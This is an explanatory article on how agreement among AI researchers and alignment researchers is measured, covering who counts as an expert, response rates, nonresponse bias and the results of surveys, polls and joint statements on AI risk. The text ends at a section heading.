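# How consensus among alignment researchers is measured through surveys and joint statements

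## What is being measured, and among whom

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are highly capable. People who work on the problem disagree about how hard it is, how soon they need a solution and how bad a failure would be. Politicians, journalists and the public still want to know what "the experts" think, and they have only a few kinds of evidence: surveys of people who publish AI research, smaller polls of people who work on AI safety, interviews, short statements that people sign, and longer documents that participants negotiate at conferences. People use the word "consensus" when discussing all of these, with at least three different meanings.

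### Three meanings of consensus

"Consensus" sometimes means only that many people hold the same opinion. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 70% of the 1,329 people who answered a question on priorities wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. This figure doesn't show why they thought so, or whether any two of them had the same reason.

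"Consensus" can also mean that many people will sign the same text. TIME reported that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and other experts, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A signature shows that someone publicly endorsed the statement, but one signatory may put the risk at 1% and another at 50%. A colleague who agrees with every word may still decline to sign, perhaps because of an employer or a dislike of open letters.

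In its strongest sense, consensus is a conclusion that a community has reached through shared evidence. Doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer because many teams using different methods kept getting the same answer, and critics had decades to find flaws in it. How much such agreement counts as evidence depends partly on how independently people reached it. Neither a survey percentage nor a list of signatures can show that a field has reached this kind of consensus. The AI Impacts team took its own data as a sign that AI research had not, because estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe varied widely. The team reasoned that the estimates would not vary so much if all experts knew of strong evidence that catastrophe was certain or implausible.

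### Which experts

"Expert" is just as ambiguous. In arguments about AI risk, it can refer to at least four groups, which range in size from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of people.

The largest group is published AI researchers, meaning people of any speciality who have published papers in AI venues or archives. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) describes a survey that O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran at University College London in June and July 2024. No list of AI researchers existed, so they built one from papers posted to the preprint archive arXiv in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and found 165,226 different authors. The list included scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI, and 32 of the eventual respondents said their job did not involve AI at all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*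 (2026) gives larger numbers because it counts inventors as well as authors. It counts 220,520 people in the United States in 2025, and the 21 countries in its chart add up to roughly 520,000. The chart omits China, which has the largest known national share of AI publications.

The staff of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, are a much smaller group, but it is growing fast. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Anthropic had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to the company's registration filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Many of these people work in sales, law or operations.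 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers in total. It also quotes David Luan, who headed an AI research lab at Amazon, as saying that fewer than 150 people are worth trusting with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

The AI safety community consists of alignment researchers and people who work on AI governance, evaluation, funding and strategy. It had a few dozen full-time members in 2017 and more than a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. The most detailed recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that there were about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, of whom 600 did technical work and 500 did not. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published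 work, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader thought the figure for 2015, about 50, was too high, and the author agreed. Another pointed out that the estimates for past years keep rising with each revision, which would suggest a present undercount of 50 to 100%. In the comments on a second copy of the analysis, the author promised to add missing organisations that a reader had listed.

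Alignment researchers, who work mainly on the technical problem itself, are the smallest group, and nobody has a good count of them. The closest figure is the 600 technical workers, but it also includes people at AI security firms and on teams that test models for dangerous abilities. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has estimated that thousands of people work on misalignment.

Some of the spread comes from definitions. The 2025 count lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises it as 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. Hiring can hardly explain a thirteenfold difference in half a year, so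 the two counts must have used different definitions of "safety". Mentat's summary criticises the column for not giving one.

Unlike medicine, alignment research has no licence or membership list to identify its practitioners. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) had to rely partly on a hand-made list of 35 labs and some individual authors to collect AI safety papers, with entries as different as the Center on Long-Term Risk and Meta. Anyone who polls alignment researchers makes a similar list, and different pollsters could reasonably choose different entries.

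The groups also do not fit neatly inside one another. Alignment researchers all belong to the AI safety community, and many work at frontier companies. But a governance specialist in that community may never have published at an AI venue, and an accountant at a frontier company belongs to none of the other groups. Papers are also a poor guide to company staff, because academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry about 11%, according to Stanford HAI.

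If all 600 technical safety workers had been on the UCL team's list of 165,226 authors and had answered at the same rate as everyone else, about 15 of them would be among the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. A survey of that kind can show what AI researchers in general think, but it provides almost no evidence about what alignment researchers think.

### Terms for reading a survey

A *sampling frame* is the list from which a survey team draws the people it invites. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports on polls from 2012 and 2013, shows how much the choice of list can matter. One list was the participants of a conference on the philosophy of AI, who were mostly theorists and often critical of big claims about easy progress. Another was the members of a Greek professional association that admits only published AI researchers, and a third was the 100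 most-cited authors in the field. The groups differed in outlook and in how readily they replied.

The *response rate* is the share of invited people who answered, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an answer. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which is the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire out of 99,516 invited. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the 4,260 responses analyzed would give a rate of 4.3%. Two papers report different rates for the same 524 responses to a survey of machine learning researchers in autumn 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives 17% of 3,030 people contacted, counting anyone who completed some part, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 20%, which implies a list of about 2,600.

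*Nonresponse bias* occurs when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who do not. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, the results will overstate the worry. One remedy is to reveal little about the topic in the invitation. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey from May 2024, the recruitment emails to AI researchers said only that the topic related to AI, and 6.2% of those who received one ended up in the sample.

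Another remedy is to check whether non-respondents differ from respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose 2016 survey had a 21% response rate, compared the demographics of respondents with those of a random sample of 399 non-respondents. This ruled out a large bias from the traits measured, but not bias from unmeasured traits such as opinion about AI. The 2019 survey team made a similar check and found that respondents had lower h-indexes, a measure of publications and citations, and worked in universities more often than non-respondents.

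A *wording effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is phrased rather than what it asks about. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some respondents estimated the chance that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event should be no more likely than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome.

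### How much the missing answers could change

Nonresponse bias sounds vague until one puts numbers on it. Suppose a pollster invites 117 people, 44 answer, and 30 of the 44 hold some view. (The 117 and the 44 come from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, a two-question survey of May 2021; the 30 is invented.) Among respondents the share is 30/44, or 68%. The other 73 people hold opinions too, and the pollster has not seen them. Write *p* for the share of those 73 who hold the view. Then

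share among all invited = (30 + 73*p*) / 117

The share is 30/117, or 26%, if none of the 73 people who did not respond hold the view (*p* = 0), and 103/117, or 88%, if all of them do (*p* = 1). The responses alone cannot narrow that range. The usual margin of error does not cover it either, because it accounts for chance in random sampling, and here the pollster invited everyone on the list.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who didn't respond. The usual one, often left unstated, is that they hold the view at the same rate as those who answered, which brings the estimate back to 68%. A more cautious pollster might assume only that the two rates are within 20 percentage points of each other, which gives a range of 56% to 81%. For a majority of all 117 to hold the view, at least 29 of the 73 nonrespondents, or 40%, would have to hold it, and readers can judge whether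 that is plausible. The pollster could also estimate the rate among nonrespondents by following up with a random 20 of them until they reply.

The width of the range is the share of people who did not answer, here 62 percentage points. More respondents narrow it only if the response rate also rises. The UCL survey had 4,260 usable answers from 99,516 invitations, so its worst-case range is about 96 points wide, wider than that of the poll with 44 answers. The range shows how much any headline percentage depends on the assumption that researchers who did not reply resemble those who did, and its extremes should not be read as likely.

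### What each instrument records

| Instrument | Who is asked | Who chooses the words | Does it record a "no"? | Are answers anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of published AI researchers | Authors from chosen venues or archives | The survey team | Yes | Usually; results appear as totals |
| Poll of the AI safety community | Staff of organisations the pollster picks | The pollster | Yes | Usually, though affiliations may show |
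| Interviews | People the interviewer picks | The interviewer asks; interviewees answer in their own words | Yes, often with reasons | Varies |
| Short joint statement | People the organisers approach, or who come forward | The drafters, before signing opens | No | Usually not |
| Negotiated consensus document | Invited participants | The participants, over several drafts | Rarely; disputed passages tend to soften or disappear | Usually not |

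Statements differ most from surveys in the column on "no". *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement for employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories the day after publication. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the day before shows 1,134, of whom 267 signed anonymously, so signatures are not always public. The list doesn't record employees who read the text and refused to sign, or those who never saw it. In the terms of the calculation above, it is a poll in which only people who agree can reply, so the signatures set a minimum for support among the staff but no maximum short of the whole workforce.

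## Surveys of published AI researchers

Published AI researchers are the easiest of these groups to survey, because their papers list their names and often their email addresses. The two largest surveys are the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 and the University College London (UCL) survey of summer 2024. In the first, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the second, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. These figures can both be true, since a person can give an event a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. The reliability of both figures depends on who responded.

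### The AI Impacts series

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions each time. In the first two rounds, the team contacted authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The sampling frame was everyone who had published at these venues in the previous year and whose contact details the team could find. The team invited around 20,000 people in 2023, according to *FAQ* (Grace 2025), a post that answers criticisms of the method.

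The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August and drew 738 responses, 17% of those contacted. The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October and drew 2,778 responses, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 results, appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025, two years after the survey. Readers who go by the journal date could easily mistake these for opinions from 2025.

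The team put much of its effort into getting busy or indifferent people to reply. They paid respondents $50 each, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Reminders seem to matter a great deal. In 2022, according to Grace, 8–9% of recipients responded to early invitations, and the rate reached about 17% after several more emails. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also tested draft questions on volunteers who thought aloud while answering. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to a random subset of respondents, so the number of answers varies widely between results.

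A 15% response rate is ordinary for this kind of survey. The team cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

The questions that stayed the same allow a comparison across the three published rounds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues in the sampling frame | 2 | 2 | 6 |
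| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
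| Year with a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The extra venues probably explain little of the change between 2022 and 2023, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58% of the total) gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

Nearly all respondents estimated the probabilities of good and bad outcomes from "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines will exist at some point, they divided 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for the worst result was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

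Each respondent also answered one of three slightly differently worded questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports means of 14% to 19%. These are well above the medians of 5% or 10% because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

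In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who answered another question, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. This can be consistent with the risk estimates, because a researcher can believe both that the public worries about the wrong things and that a real danger exists.

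Respondents' worry did not clearly rise or fall between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%. But the mean answers to the two direct extinction questions asked in both years hardly changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on one and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the other. Only about 150 people answered each of these questions in 2022, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

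Grace also concedes that nobody knows exactly what respondents had in mind. The direct questions combine extinction with permanent loss of power, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. The answers therefore don't support quoting the result as "a 5% chance of extinction."

The 70% who want more priority for AI safety research were given a broad definition of it, which covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, including policy research and work on making algorithms easier to interpret. A better measure of opinion on alignment comes from questions about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in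 AI. However, respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other things.

Respondents were divided on which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% chose the current rate and 38% chose a faster one.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

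Critics of the 5% figure suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation from AI Impacts. The organisation has links to the AI safety community, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk, paid for the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the critics' side. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation because of how the questions framed the subject. Another critic, who had not replied to an invitation, suspected that junior people answer more often than senior ones.

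Junior researchers may well be overrepresented, since respondents to the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers had lower citation scores than non-respondents. This would make little difference to the probabilities given to extremely bad outcomes, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that seniority had little effect on them in the 2023 data.

Grace makes several arguments against the larger charge. If unworried people disliked the questions about extinction, some of them should have quit when they reached them, but about 95% of the people who answered anything got to the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried respondents, the median answer would still be 5%. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

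Grace accepts that members of the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which Grace treats as a rough upper limit on the community's share. The most useful check is to exclude everyone with more than a slight interest. Among respondents who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or similar was still 5%, so enthusiasts cannot explain that figure.

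This check still covers only people who replied, and roughly 85% of those invited did not. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Using the method from the previous section, fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have to do the same for the median among everyone invited to drop below 5%. That gap of nine percentage points isn't enormous, and nobody has measured whether it exists. The respondents who had barely thought about the subject are probably the best available stand-in for researchers who ignored the email, and their answers show no sign of such a gap.

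Researchers who refuse because of their opinions, as Dietterich did, are harder to account for. In 2024 the team included a link that let people explain why they didn't want to take part. Only a dozen out of tens of thousands did so, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI progress. Grace considers it possible but unlikely that refusals over opinion account for something like 10% of non-respondents. Suppose that figure is right, that all the refusers would have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. Then 53% of all those invited would still give at least 5%, and the median would not fall below 5%. If two in every twelve non-respondents were refusers, the share would be just under half and the median would fall below 5%.

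A small non-response bias could change the exact median, but the broader finding would hold under a much larger one. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more, over a fifth of everyone invited would still do so. Some of the measurable bias would make the results understate concern. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to reply than average, and those who did reply gave higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

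Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find and that much of the money went to respondents, to raise the response rate. On her view, it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing a bias to please a funder who wanted it. That seems a fair answer to the suggestion of deliberate distortion, but not to the complaint that people who already take extinction seriously chose the questions.

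### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and their estimates have dated quickly. The combined forecast put the chance at 50% that AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by about 2045, and that it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that in July 2024, nine months after the survey, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Olympiad problems are easier than research mathematics, but the median forecast for human-level AI on the forecasting site Metaculus also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

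Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a more recent panel that underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a difficult programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of the problems. The problems change over time, so later scores on other sets could be lower.

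The respondents to the AI Impacts survey are experts in building AI, but the team never presented them as skilled forecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns that their predictions should not be treated as a reliable guide to the truth. The forecasts are best read as a record of what people in the field expected in October 2023.

Researchers' opinion on how soon AI will arrive can change a lot without changing their opinion on how dangerous it will be. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. So the fact that AI has since moved faster than researchers expected doesn't necessarily mean they are more worried now, and the risk estimates may be less out of date than the timeline forecasts.

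Grace ran a newer round in 2024 that ought to settle this. In October 2025 Grace described its results as "coming soon", but they were not in the AI Impacts blog's list of posts in January 2026, and a reader has since asked for them in a comment on the FAQ. The blog's main addition after the 2023 results was a December 2024 reanalysis of the same data.

### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about benefits, worries and responsibilities instead of probabilities of catastrophe. They took some questions from surveys of the British public so that they could compare researchers' answers with the public's. They object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe because this treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also note that the AI Impacts series comes from an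 organisation with a focus on existential risk.

The survey team picked 99,516 people at random from its list of arXiv authors and emailed each an invitation and two reminders. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, was available only in English, and offered no payment. The team analysed 4,260 of the 5,318 completed questionnaires. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations; a quarter worked in the United States and 8% in China. The first results came out in spring 2025 and the full analysis in March 2026, about 20 months after the survey closed.

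Grace considers this survey weaker than the AI Impacts one in most respects, and compares its response rate of 4% with 15% for AI Impacts. These rates aren't comparable, because the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% includes only those whose answers the UCL team analysed. The rates for AI Impacts and UCL are 15% and 7.6% if they count everyone who began, and 14% and 5.3% if they count only those who finished. The AI Impacts rate is higher on both measures, but by a factor of about two rather than four.

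Grace also criticises the team for not reporting efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and for leaving out 20% of completed questionnaires. According to the 2026 paper, the team left these out because the respondents had not ticked a consent box. Grace seems to be right about nonresponse bias. The UCL team assumes some self-selection, since people who want to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but it gives no comparison of respondents with non-respondents.

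The results suggest that AI researchers are fairly optimistic. Of the respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or are in balance with them, and 9% thought that the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 survey of the UK public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes researchers who see large benefits and equally large risks. But Tech Brew (2025) reported from the first results that about four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. About half (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work.

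The best-known finding comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%) both ranked below hype (5.1%). The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology whose dangers come from how people use it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that the answers are valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, not for predicting anything.

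The answers cover a wide range, but their ranking depends on how finely the team divided the categories. Worries that an alignment researcher might group together appear in at least five categories: existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together they total 12%, slightly more than malicious use. That total is an upper limit, because one answer could count in several categories, and some of the answers about safety or advanced AI may have had nothing to do with loss of control. The team reports that malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together account for nearly 25% of answers. By these totals, worry about how people use AI is still about twice as common as worry about AI that people can't control, but the difference is much smaller than the headline figure of 3% suggests.

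These worries varied with people's beliefs about AGI. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who didn't.

### Smaller surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues, who describe the respondents as members of the association, report that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. When asked to choose between priorities, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The second result is weak evidence of how the respondents would trade safety against progress, because few people would favor an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit.

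Other polls of similar groups found different levels of concern. In the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, 327 of 6,323 computational linguists answered a survey that asked whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% of respondents agreed. Of 216 computer science professors polled in 2023, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists all three surveys and describes its own results as broadly in line with such surveys, while noting that those surveys differ substantially from one another.

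A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues may help explain why headlines conflict. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 41% of these scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Such people will look relaxed if asked about the balance of risks and benefits, but alarmed if asked about the chance of disaster.

### A report of majority support for slowing down

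*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in Digital Journal on 7 November 2026, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is the most recent claim about AI researchers' views, and it would mark a large change in opinion if it holds up. The summary presents the result as a sign that unease about the pace of development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The headline and summary do not give the survey's sponsor, the number of respondents, the list they were drawn from or the wording of the question.

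Without those details the figure can't show a trend. In October 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress, but that question was about all AI progress worldwide and had no option to stop, so comparing the 35% with "more than half" doesn't show that support has grown. Supporting a slowdown of frontier development alone is a smaller concession, since most AI researchers do not work on frontier systems and would lose little from a pause. The answer options matter too, because "slow down or stop" may have been offered alongside "carry on" and "speed up", or it may have combined people who want a brief delay with people who want a permanent ban. The result could also depend on whether a campaign group, a news organisation or a university sent the invitations, since that affects who replies.

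A real change of this size is possible after three years of rapid progress, but anyone citing the survey as evidence of it would first need to see the questionnaire and response rate.

### How many of the respondents work on alignment

None of these surveys was designed to measure the opinions of alignment researchers, and none reached enough of them to do so. The UCL data might include about 15 people who do technical safety work, as estimated in the previous section. The AI Impacts survey has a narrower sampling frame and a higher response rate, so its share could be larger. On the generous assumption that all 600 technical safety workers from the 2025 count had published at one of the six venues in the year before the 2023 survey, and that 15% of them replied, they would account for 90 respondents, or 3% of the total. The true number is probably lower, since the field was smaller in 2023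 and some alignment researchers publish their work online without submitting it to a conference. Even if all 600 had been eligible and twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would account for only 6 or 7% of respondents.

The team put most questions to only some respondents, so the numbers for any one question are even smaller. The version of the extinction question about human inability to control AI had 661 answers, perhaps 20 of them from these 90 people. The median would probably have been about the same whether they had all answered 1% or all answered 90%.

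The respondents closest to alignment specialists in these data are those who said they had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace reports that their estimates of extreme risk were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. Because the group includes anyone with a strong interest in the subject, whatever their job, its answers are only weak evidence of which way alignment researchers might differ from the rest of the field, and not a reliable guide to how much.

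## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

Few people have polled alignment researchers, although that is the most direct way to learn what they think. The field has no membership list to sample from, so pollsters have found respondents through employers, online forums and a conference. These respondents tend to be much more worried about AI than published AI researchers are, though it isn't obvious why.

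### Two questions in 2021

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are known for pessimism about alignment, ran a short poll from 3 to 26 May 2021. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy passed the poll on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics. The figure of 117 invitees is approximate, partly because the message at OpenAI went to a chat channel of 85 people, asking only those who fitted the description to reply.

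Both questions were about the chance that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended in the second. According to a note, the first question compared our future with one in which society had made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built AGI.

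The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* links to the anonymised answers. The answers to the second question break down as follows.

| Probability given to the second question | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 |
| 10–24% | 13 |
| 25–49% | 8 |
| 50–74% | 12 |
| 75% or more | 6 |
| A range (10–90%) instead of a number | 1 |

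The answers range from 2% to 98%, with a median of 30%. Only eight people answered between 25% and 49%, so the median is not a typical view. Most respondents gave either a clearly lower figure or one of 50% or higher.

Many respondents attached caveats that the totals leave out. One had spent about three minutes on the question. Another wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could change the answer by tens of percentage points. The person who gave a range did so because no single number felt stable. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One who gave 50% would have said about 15% on a narrower reading that excluded futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. Another pointed out that "drastically less than it could have been" covers both the destruction of the world and a wonderful future that might have been far better, and gave an answer between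 the two readings. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction, for which some respondents would have given a lower number.

The respondent whose two answers differed most gave 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, reasoning that technical research is necessary but nowhere near sufficient. Several others made the related point that even if researchers solve alignment, the company building the AI might ignore them.

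Answers varied widely by employer. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a median of 70% on the second question, and the six from OpenAI had a median of 26%. These groups are tiny, and 17 people gave no employer, but they suggest that the results of a poll of "safety researchers" depend heavily on which organisations it reaches. A similar survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett in August 2020 went to some of the same organisations and several others. Its 75 respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, even though their question also covered deliberate misuse. MIRI staff made up about 2% of those who named an employer in that survey and 19% in Bensinger's, but this can't fully explain the lower estimates, since Bensinger's respondents from the other named organisations still had a median of 26%. Bensinger thought respondents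 might also have leaned towards the asker's known views.

People inside the field had trouble predicting the result. In 2017 Bensinger had estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability of more than 10% in answer to something close to the first question. In the poll, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58%) did so. Others guessed too low. Before the results came out, a commenter on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* guessed that MIRI staff would average about 50%, but the five who identified themselves averaged 70% on the first question and 80% on the second.

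### AE Studio's survey of 2024

The largest poll of alignment researchers so far came from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) published the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* on 3 May 2024, about a month after launching the survey. They found nearly all of their roughly 125 respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Anyone who saw the post could fill in the form, so the survey has no sampling frame and no response rate. The company gave $40 for each eligible respondent to an AI safety organisation of the respondent's choice.

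Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale. Later they predicted what the alignment community as a whole believed about the same statements.

Respondents most often chose "somewhat disagree" when asked whether alignment research was "on track" to solve the problem before AGI arrives. Berg and colleagues charted the answers and gave no percentage in their text, but they describe the result as general disbelief. Respondents also doubted that current research covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio pursues what it calls neglected approaches, and Berg and colleagues took both results as support for that work.

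The "on track" statement combines a judgement about research with a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A researcher who is happy with the research but expects AGI within three years would disagree with it, and so would one who thinks the whole field is on the wrong path. More agreement in a later poll would therefore not by itself show that alignment had advanced, because respondents might just expect AGI later than they did before.

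Respondents were most enthusiastic about two research approaches, evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). They were less enthusiastic about methods for making current models behave, such as fine-tuning and removing deception, less still about plans to have AI solve alignment, and least about theoretical work. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they bring quick, measurable and prestigious progress, and they warn against concluding that everyone should move into them.

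Respondents predicted this ranking accurately. They did much worse on other topics:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues would.
- They predicted that colleagues would see work on AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment research. Most colleagues did not.
- They underestimated how hopeful the community was about making significant progress on alignment before AGI.

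The last result fits with the gloomy answers about being on track, because a researcher can expect real progress and still think it will fall short. Together, these errors are a good reason to distrust informal claims about what "everyone in the field" thinks, including claims by people who work in it.

More than 60% of respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". A commenter on AE Studio's Effective Altruism Forum post objected that this combines two questions. The company replied that it only wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable, and either answer would show that. The reply is reasonable, but it means the figure can't be cited as majority support for a pause.

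### Whether AE Studio reached the right people

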